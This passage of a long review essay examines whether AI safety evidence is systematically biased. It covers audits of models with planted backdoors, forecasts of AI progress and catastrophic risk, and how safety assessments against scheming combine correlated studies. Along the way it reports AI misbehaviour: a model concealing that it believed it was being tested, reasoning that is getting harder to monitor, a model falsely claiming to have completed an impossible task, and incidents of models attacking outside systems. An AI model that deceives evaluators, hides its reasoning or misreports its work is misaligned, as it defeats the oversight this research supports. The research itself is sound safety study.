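According to the paper, even if a network runs one particular algorithm, and so has one true explanation, that doesn't help unless the evidence singles out that explanation. I find this persuasive for claims about *the* circuit behind a behaviour, but a partial explanation can still be useful. Someone who knows only about A can correctly predict that the model will refuse when A is working, but would be wrong to expect it to comply when A is disabled.

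### Finding what someone has hidden

Auditing tests with a planted flaw are harder to pass, because auditors either name the flaw or they don't. A plausible story isn't enough.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applies such a test to a tool that translates activations into sentences. One copy of a model describes an activation, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code in which "the user is a nurse" means something else.

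The descriptions nevertheless became more informative as training went on. For example, they revealed a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. AI agents with the tool also did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This is better evidence than the descriptions' plausibility, because the researchers knew what the flaw was.

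In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined individual neurons instead of using a trained tool, comparing each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron before finetuning. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. In a separate task, detecting harmful text, neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

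Success at finding planted flaws is only half of what a developer needs to know. If every model in a test has a flaw, an auditor who always reports one will never raise a false alarm. Here is what could happen with 1,000 real models, 50 of them flawed, if auditors catch 90 percent of flaws but also report one in 20 percent of clean models:

| | Auditors report a flaw | Auditors report nothing |
|---|---|---|
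| 50 flawed models | 45 | 5 |
| 950 clean models | 190 | 760 |

Fewer than one in five of the auditors' warnings would be right. An auditing test therefore needs to include clean models too, and auditors shouldn't know how many are clean.

### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

Planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that develop gradually over the whole of training. Researchers usually plant them through a short period of extra training, so auditors who have the model from before that period can look for what changed. When a flaw develops gradually, there is no clean version to compare with.

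However, Shone and Dunlap found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had, so planted behaviours may be built from the same parts as natural ones. A tool that reads those parts correctly is therefore more likely to work on both, though a natural flaw may still be harder to notice.

Anthropic has also used the translation tool on a model without a planted flaw. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers found signs that the model sometimes believed it was being tested and didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no known right answer to check this against, so they looked for support from other methods, such as changing the prompt. Agreement between methods is more reassuring if they can fail in different ways than if they share a weakness, as did the raters who all missed the same bugs.

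Looking inside a model can also correct a misleading test score. Some developers try to make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, then check that the models do badly on questions about it. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge but leave it in the model, so the test scores alone would have given too optimistic a picture.

### Should auditing have a score?

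Some researchers want to make auditing a science with measurable scores, such as how often a method finds planted flaws. They argue that projects today get their main feedback from how well other people receive the paper, so a few influential people decide what counts as progress. A shared score would let newcomers show that their method works without winning those people over.

Critics reply that scientists already get plenty of feedback from experiments, whatever their colleagues think. They say good researchers can judge their own work, and that disagreement about which approach will work is healthy in a young field. They argue that a metric wouldn't have improved Einstein's thought experiments, and that if everyone works to raise the best available score, the field may grow quickly but neglect ideas the score can't measure.

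Supporters answer that alignment is partly engineering, with a particular goal, and that feedback from experiments helps less when few people can tell what a result means. The random-network results support them on this point. Researchers had run many experiments with sparse autoencoders, but a high description score was still weaker evidence than it seemed. Self-judgment is also a weak safeguard for people whose confidence comes from checks that a random network could pass.

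The critics are right that a score would be a proxy. Auditors could learn the habits of whoever plants the flaws and improve at the test without improving at finding natural flaws. Having new people plant new kinds of flaw each time would make that harder, but it would also make scores from different years less comparable.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models down into understandable parts and fully explain how those parts work together. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

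Part of the reason is that other checks may be getting weaker. Developers can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to explain real incidents, such as models attacking outside computer systems, and these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" at the time.

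Lindsey says the methods for monitoring internal activity are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. They can still catch problems that someone reading the model's outputs would miss. A false alarm wastes some of an investigator's time if other evidence can refute it, but a missed warning could be serious if developers had stopped looking elsewhere. The admission is credible because it comes from people with a stake in the tools, though the change of priorities doesn't test any claim.

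### Do the mistakes lean towards finding meaning?

Most of the failures here are false positives. Saliency maps, probes, feature descriptions and circuits have all made random networks look meaningful. But random networks can reveal only this kind of error, because they contain nothing to miss. A fair count would also need networks with known contents, so that researchers could measure how much their tools overlook. There are examples of this opposite error too. Switching off one of two interchangeable parts can miss what that part does, and the first assessment of steering with sparse autoencoders was partly too negative.

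Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that the field made a large mistake of this opposite kind. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image network where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily, a view that helped make sparse autoencoders popular. It was the only such circuit they showed and the only one he ever saw, and he now thinks they misread it.

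In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons as interpretable. In preliminary audits of the newer model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire estimate that about 90 percent of the units they count have one main job. Some of the difference comes from better tools. For example, one neuron that responds to the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs until they noticed that it often predicts the word "boat". A tool that analyzed only earlier words had not revealed this.

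The two percentages come from different models and standards, and Cammarata says that the new one depends on what counts as a single job. The new percentage would be more informative if it were compared with the result of the same audit on a randomised network. Goodfire also has a stronger kind of evidence. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9 percent. But the loss is an average, and a rare dangerous behaviour could depend on activity that hardly affects it.

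Weak comparisons are the best-supported explanation for the errors towards finding meaning. Heap and colleagues picked their features at random, so choosing the most impressive ones can't explain the high scores. A language model wrote and graded the descriptions, so the scores didn't depend on a researcher's wish to find something. Selection probably adds to the problem when researchers search thousands of features and publish the most striking, though none of these tests measures how much. The best-looking of ten explanations is usually overrated for the same reason.

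They also don't vary what researchers want, so they are poor evidence about motive. A motive could still affect whether someone runs a control that might make their own tool look worthless. Cammarata's case is harder to explain by motive, because he had feared that networks were hopelessly tangled, yet he believed it for years based on evidence he now thinks he misread.

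## Do forecasts of AI progress and AI risk err in a consistent direction?

Interpretability researchers can plant a known answer in a network and check whether their tools find it, but forecasters have to wait for events to show whether they were right. Benchmark forecasts resolve soon. Forecasts of when AI will match people at most kinds of work may take decades to resolve, and people may disagree about whether it has happened. Researchers may never be able to score a probability of catastrophe by 2100 in a useful way.

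### Forecasts that have come due

The best-documented test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 people forecast both long-term threats to humanity and many short-term developments. Some were experts in fields such as AI, climate or nuclear weapons. The others were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on questions that resolve within about two years. The organisers later scored the first 38 of the 172 questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes. Here are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened in AI:

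| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters more than experts. If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so one surprise could explain them all. Even so, the chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3 percent for superforecasters and 8.6 percent for experts.

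The tournament's participants expected too much of climate technology, so they didn't underestimate new technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 1/32 of the superforecasters' median forecast and 1/60 of the experts'. In both fields, experts expected more progress than superforecasters, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. The AI experts may therefore have done better partly because experts tend to expect a lot of progress in their own field.

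Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a rule that always predicts no change. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A habit of expecting little change works well on such questions and badly on AI benchmarks, so it could explain much of the superforecasters' error even if no motive biased their forecasts.

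People who already expected fast progress did better on benchmarks. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that most came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and that they tended to be junior, to expect advanced AI fairly soon and to see a high risk of catastrophe. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecast was nonetheless about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. They underestimated the AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two.

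This doesn't show that the survey respondents were better forecasters than the people in the tournament. The respondents had to look only a year ahead, and OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open.

Even when a forecast gives a clear number, its graders can have some choice in how to score it. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and later graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. One measure was the length of coding task that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. It had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a corrected version of the forecast, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the original graph, which contained an error. The forecast therefore looks almost exactly right if graders use the corrected version, but much too fast if they use the original graph. The group reported both figures.

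Newer forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys several hundred experts, also look too low. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. In summer 2025, the median expert gave this a 10 percent chance by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Experts disagreed widely about 2030, with the top quarter giving at least 50 percent and the bottom quarter 10 percent or less. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Many people with low forecasts had pointed out that the prize's rules require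 a wait of at least two years after publication, so they may have been forecasting when the prize would be awarded more than when a problem would be solved.

In spring 2026, the panel forecast AI's 80 percent time horizon at the end of the year, meaning the length of software task it would be able to complete 80 percent of the time. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. In November, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That rate is for the 50 percent horizon, but if the 80 percent horizon grew as fast, it would have reached about 10 hours by November.

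Panel members have also raised their expectations of AI's impact on society. In 2025 and again nine months later, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Experts raised their ratings by 0.20 levels on average and superforecasters by 0.39. Unbiased forecasters' revisions should average about zero over many unrelated questions, but this is a single question and everyone had seen the same nine months of news, so the increases are better evidence of one shared surprise than of a lasting bias.

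Leaders of AI companies have overestimated AI progress at least once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* quotes Elon Musk, who wrote in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and that period hasn't ended yet. On current evidence, most expert and superforecaster panels have underestimated AI progress over one to three years, while some people who sell AI have overestimated it.

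### Dates that depend on the question

Errors are harder to measure for forecasts of general AI, because people answer differently depending on how the question defines it. The best-known example is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, which asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave this a 50 percent chance by 2047. For machines able to do every occupation, the 50 percent date was 2116.

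An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The forecast date for every occupation therefore shouldn't be later than the date for every task, but it is 69 years later. At least one of the forecasts must be off by 34 years or more, though nobody can say yet which one. People may think of nurses and judges when asked about "every occupation", and of things computers already do when asked about "every task".

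LEAP's 2026 survey used a stricter definition than most. An AI system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the person. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, put the date at 2050.

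For that question, forecasters predict what other panel members will say, which can cause confusion. In an earlier LEAP question, they predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The first report presented the average answers as probabilities, including a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that a predicted share is not a probability. Someone who is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" and 50 percent "moderate" thinks there is no chance that "rapid" will be the most common answer. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording.

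### Do people predict AI just in time to save themselves?

Forecasts of general AI have allowed one fairly direct test of whether motives bias predictions. If advanced AI might cure ageing, people have a reason to hope it arrives before they die. According to the "Maes-Garreau law", they tend to predict a date just within their own lifetime. This can be tested because people differ in how long they have left to live. If everyone expected to live to 80 and followed the law exactly, a 30-year-old would predict AI in 50 years and a 60-year-old in 20.

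According to the Maes-Garreau law, people tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) studied a database of 95 published predictions. Sotala subtracted each person's predicted wait for AI from their remaining life expectancy. If the law held, the results should have clustered around zero, but *AI timeline predictions* found little sign of this. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* later reported a correlation of −0.017 between people's age and their predicted wait, whereas the law implies a correlation close to −1.

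The data include only a few dozen people of known age, so the test could easily have missed a weak effect. The result is compatible with a true correlation of around −0.25. People may also want AI to arrive soon for their children's sake, or to see it before they retire, and this test wouldn't detect those wishes. But the result counts strongly against the simple claim that fear of death determines the date people forecast.

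Over a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, among experts and non-experts alike. One possible reason is that a date in this range is close enough to interest people but too distant to embarrass the forecaster soon. That bias would depend directly on missing feedback. But people may also choose 20 years because it is a round number, and those who expect AI in two centuries may not bother to publish a prediction.

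The paper also wrongly concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which many readers took as evidence that the experts had no special knowledge. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this conclusion to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The correction took four years, even though the data were available to check.

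### Five percent or ninety?

Estimates of catastrophe have even fewer checks. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, write that the subject has slow feedback on accuracy and few good proxies for long-run outcomes. Under these conditions, how someone sets up an estimate can matter as much as what they know.

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 estimate is a product of six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened. This table gives his figures for 2070 and shows how they change if a small bias raises the odds of every step by half or lowers them by a third.

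| Step | Lowered | Carlsmith | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build capable AI agents that make plans | 55% | 65% | 74% |
| They have strong reasons to build them | 73% | 80% | 86% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than tempting but unsafe ones | 31% | 40% | 50% |
| Some of them seek power in very harmful ways | 55% | 65% | 74% |
| Humanity permanently loses control as a result | 31% | 40% | 50% |
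| This is an existential catastrophe | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| **All six** | **2%** | **5%** | **11%** |

None of the adjusted figures looks unreasonable next to Carlsmith's, but they change the result by a factor of more than five. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to over 10 percent.

In Nate Soares's estimate of over 90 percent, by contrast, every doubt about one of his three conditions for a good outcome raises the estimated risk. Someone who knew nothing about any of the steps or conditions, and gave each of them 50 percent, would get a risk of 1.6 percent using Carlsmith's structure and 87.5 percent using Soares's.

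Part of this gap comes from treating the steps as independent. They probably share causes, such as how hard alignment turns out to be. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each of Carlsmith's steps has a 90 percent chance in the dangerous world and a 10 percent chance in the safe one. Every step still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the risk rises to 27 percent. If Soares's conditions depend on a shared cause in the same way, the risk under his structure falls to 63.5 percent. Carlsmith asks for each probability given the earlier steps, which should account for this dependence, but only if readers really imagine a world where the first five steps have happened before they judge the sixth.

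A person's conclusion may also shape how they structure the estimate. Someone who finds catastrophe implausible will naturally ask what would have to happen to cause it, while someone who expects it will ask what could prevent it. Each gets an answer that seems to confirm what they already believed. A simple precaution is to make the estimate both ways and treat the difference between the results as a measure of how little the person knows.

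The format of the answer can have an even larger effect. The comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* discuss a survey of the public by the tournament's organisers. People who estimated extinction risk as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave figures about six orders of magnitude lower than people who used percentages, roughly the difference between 5 percent and 1 in 20 million. Commenters suggested that percentages make people think of numbers from 1 to 99, while odds remind them of lotteries.

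An institute staff member replied that this probably affected the tournament's participants less, since the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That seems likely, but a critic answered that even a much smaller effect could change an estimate a thousandfold. Until someone repeats the experiment with experts, their percentages also deserve some suspicion.

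### Who gives high estimates?

In the tournament, the median domain expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. They disagreed most about AI. This gap doesn't establish that knowledge makes people more worried, or that specialists exaggerate the danger of what they study, because the groups differed in more than expertise. About 42 percent of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI risk a priority, compared with only 9 percent of the superforecasters. The groups also differed in their willingness to spend months debating these risks, as about half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

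*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people who work on or study AI. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. All the averages for safety researchers are multiples of one seventh, so they appear to come from seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

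People who knew more of the arguments were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. Some of it may, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about the risks, and those who find the arguments silly soon stop reading.

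Field's survey also included an experiment that could help separate these explanations. It randomly assigned people to read one of four texts, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per text, and the texts took less than five minutes to read. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of brief exposure but provides little evidence about the effect of years of exposure.

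There is even less evidence about how employers affect forecasts. In LEAP's first three surveys, computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers made similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 7.8 percent were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent. This counts against the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI and people in industry are enthusiastic. However, only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for one of five leading AI companies, and the questions were mostly about progress, not danger. The surveys could therefore miss a bias among a company's staff about the safety of its own products.

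Opinions differed much more within each profession than between professions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the other half to the uncertainty each expert expressed.

### What people might want to believe

Many people have reasons to prefer a particular forecast, but those reasons don't divide neatly into optimism and pessimism. The head of an AI company needs investors to believe that progress will be fast and the danger manageable. A safety researcher's work matters most, and attracts the most funding, if progress is fast and the danger is great. An academic whose methods the new systems may replace might prefer to think that progress will soon slow, which would also make catastrophe less likely. In a survey only about risk, the company head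 and the academic would appear to agree, though they have reasons to prefer opposite forecasts of progress.

Hope probably affects nearly everyone, since most people want to live and to see their children grow up. But a frightening belief can be rewarding too. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* mentions people's attachment to their theories and groups, and to an image of themselves as farsighted or "willing to look doom in the face". Sceptics may have an equally flattering image of themselves as people who don't fall for hype. Results that would contradict either self-image are unlikely to come soon.

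Group standing is perhaps the easiest of these motives to see in the data. In a project that followed the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The participants looked for events that would change their minds by 2030, and one of the most informative for both groups was whether their peers had changed their minds. The institute thinks the more likely explanation is that people would take this as a sign of important new evidence, not that they simply want to fit in. Both could be true, and an outside observer couldn't tell them apart.

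In the tournament, people who gave higher estimates of AI risk also gave higher estimates of the risk from pandemics and nuclear war. Financial interest can't fully explain this pattern, because shares in an AI company give nobody a reason to play down nuclear war. A general view of how fragile civilisation is, or an anxious or calm temperament, would explain it better.

### Honest disagreement

Both sides may have reasoned well from different assumptions. The follow-up project supports this to some extent. At the start, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 25 percent among concerned participants and 0.1 percent among sceptics. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the medians were 20 percent and 0.12 percent. Participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

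Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as it was to many large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group also trusted long theoretical arguments more. Neither position is obviously irrational. The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years, with the concerned group giving a median probability of 40 percent to severe harm from AI and the sceptics 30 percent. Many sceptics found even their own estimates worryingly high.

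Honest people who see the same evidence can end up further apart. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe at 25 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent. Both then see a warning that is ten times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the first should move to 77 percent and the second to 1 percent. Both have reasoned correctly, yet the gap has grown from about 25 percentage points to 76. Little's proof implies that an observer who sees only people's final estimates can't tell honest disagreement from motivated reasoning.

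Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find it puzzling that four months of argument in the tournament, with rewards for persuading others, changed so few minds. People who regard each other as sensible should treat each other's opinions as evidence and move at least partway toward each other. They also report that strong believers in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how much risk other people would forecast. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views more freely when they are less likely to face embarrassing feedback.

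This is close to the main hypothesis and is the best evidence for it in forecasting. But someone who honestly thinks that AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable than people would produce the same pattern of extreme forecasts, because they have no reason to expect anything strange in the next two years. To test the explanation, researchers would need to have people forecast the same event but lead only some of them to expect to learn the answer, much as Drobner did with intelligence tests.

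Track records haven't settled the matter. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. More questions will resolve in 2030, but the answers may not help much. One of the most useful questions the two groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would discover that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would reduce a typical gap between a concerned and a sceptical participant from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5.

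## What happens when weakly checked judgments are combined into a safety assessment?

Before a developer releases a model, somebody has to decide whether it is safe enough. They have to draw one conclusion from evidence that may include test scores, findings from inside the network, reports from staff and forecasts of what the model could do. Bowkis and colleagues call this conclusion an overall safety assessment. It can be a long risk report or one person's opinion. In their paper, it is an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden goal.

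Direct tests would be unsafe, so researchers base a safety assessment on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on deliberately flawed models. Assessors then have the difficult task of judging how much those results show about the model's behaviour elsewhere. They also have to judge how strong the combined evidence is, which is hard when many of the results rely on the same assumptions.

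In its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it didn't believe the model was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. If that belief were wrong, many favourable results could be misleading at once.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said it had become less certain after incidents during cybersecurity tests came to light. So outside events can correct an assessment, but they can hardly prove a rating of "low" wrong, because the rating has no stated probability.

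### How errors could get through

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on aligning their successors. Each generation helps produce the safety assessment for the next. If every assessment had a 5 percent chance of being wrongly reassuring, and these errors were independent, the chance of at least one such error in ten generations would be about 40 percent.

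Even if the agents aren't sabotaging the work, errors can enter individual studies because people train the agents with feedback that is flawed on hard-to-supervise tasks. The agents learn to make mistakes that people approve of, and reviewers with the same blind spots miss those mistakes. Errors can also enter when someone combines the studies, even if every study is correct and states its uncertainty accurately.

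Most sciences recover from such errors by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "ether", and the idea was abandoned after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. But a developer who acts on an overoptimistic safety assessment may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors may be harder to spot in research by AI agents than in research by people:

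- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that people miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't, and reviewers may not think to look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal the test to the model it is testing.
- Copies of one model share training data and internal parameters, so they are likely to repeat the same error in many studies.
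- Agents can produce far more studies than people can, which leaves reviewers less time for each and makes shared assumptions harder to trace.
- Aligning a superintelligent system may require arguments that people can't follow.

These are predictions, and the paper doesn't measure whether AI research contains more undetected errors than human research. It cites present-day failures, such as convincing but false proofs, and a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed an impossible coding task 29 percent of the time. But it says many current errors are fairly easy to catch. AI agents could also help with the problem of correlated evidence by studying the same question with several methods when a human team would have the resources for only one, provided the methods could fail for different reasons.

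### Ten favourable studies

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Their example has no numbers, so the ones here are invented.

Suppose a developer starts by giving the model a 20 percent chance of scheming, or odds of 1 to 4. A model that isn't scheming passes every study. The theory has a 10 percent chance of being false, in which case a schemer passes every study too. If the theory is true, a schemer passes each study a third of the time. Its overall chance of passing any one study is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3, or 40 percent. By Bayes' rule,

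new odds of scheming = old odds × chance that a schemer passes every study

If the developer treats the studies as independent, that chance is 0.4 to the power of 10, or about 1 in 9,500, and the odds of scheming fall to about 1 to 38,000. But the theory is either true for all ten studies or false for all ten, so the correct figure is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰, or just over 10 percent, and the odds fall only to 1 to 40.

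| Favourable studies | Probability of scheming, if treated as independent | Probability of scheming, allowing for the shared theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.26% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 2.4% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 2.4% |

After ten studies, the true risk is 2.4 percent, more than 900 times what the developer believes, even though nobody has misreported a result. Ninety more studies of the same kind wouldn't help, but one equally strong study that didn't rely on the theory would cut the risk to 1 percent.

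The estimated risk now depends almost entirely on the 10 percent chance that the theory is false. If that chance were 1 percent, the risk after ten studies would be 0.25 percent, and if it were 30 percent, the risk would be 7 percent. The studies provide little help in choosing between these figures. Ten passes would only raise the chance that the theory is false from 10 to 12 percent, because a model that isn't scheming passes whether or not the theory is true.

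In practice, people may not know which assumptions the studies share. Agents trained against the same reward model inherit its biases, human reviewers share biases, and a whole field may use the same methods. Checking the studies two at a time won't find every connection. Suppose studies A and B are each wrong half the time, independently, and C is wrong exactly when A and B are both right or both wrong. Any two of the three look unrelated, but all three are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as they would be by chance.

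The connections can also change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to manipulate its own training, which would undermine every paper that had assumed it couldn't. Engineers who write safety cases sometimes map how their pieces of evidence depend on each other, but the map can include only connections somebody has thought of. An agent could instead pick a few key papers for people to read closely, but the developer would then have to trust the agent's choice.

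### When the evidence is a staff survey

In early 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers. Anthropic's rules required a written case that the company had dealt with the main risks before a model reached that point. Opus 4.6 did so well on most automated tests that they could no longer rule the capability out. According to the model's system card, the decision therefore rested "primarily" on a survey of 16 technical staff, who said whether Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher after up to three months of work on its tools.

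| First answer | Staff |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
| Likely within three months | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Anthropic contacted the five people who hadn't answered "unlikely", several of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. It reported that all five had either meant a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The card's summary gives the result as 0 of 16.

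METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never directly given the new answer. It also criticised the answer options, because "unlikely" meant any chance below 50 percent. Staff who put the chance at 1 percent and staff who put it at 45 percent would have ticked the same box, so even 16 sincere answers of "unlikely" couldn't establish that the risk was very low. The questionnaire also described itself to staff as a main input to the decision, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

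Following up only with people who gave unwelcome answers can bias a survey even if every conversation is fair. Suppose that 50 of 100 staff would say on reflection that a model is ready, and that ten people on each side tick the wrong box. The mistakes cancel out, so the count is still 50. If "ready" is the unwelcome answer and the company talks only to the people who gave it, it corrects their ten mistakes but not the other ten, and the count falls to 40. Dawson and colleagues' students did something similar when they looked for counterexamples mainly to the rules they disliked.

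There isn't much evidence that Anthropic wanted a particular answer. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but found no reason to think that the company had put strong pressure on anyone. Anthropic itself called its case weaker than for any previous model, and published a report on the risk of sabotage as a precaution. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of outside evidence. Its own tests had found limits to the model's abilities, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. (Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of METR's review, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing.)

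For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so within three months. This time the company didn't follow up with them, though it suspected that talking to them would have lowered the numbers. By then it had changed its threshold to a model that could replace all of its researchers or roughly double the pace of AI progress.

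The decision that Mythos Preview fell short rested mainly on the judgment of one official, who had talked to employees and watched how research was going. The system card concedes that the basis for this judgment is "inherently difficult" to make clear to others. The judgment drew on far more experience of the model than a short questionnaire could collect, but it gave outsiders less to check. For Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could also cite external tests by METR that agreed with its own findings.

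### Developers who thought they were faster

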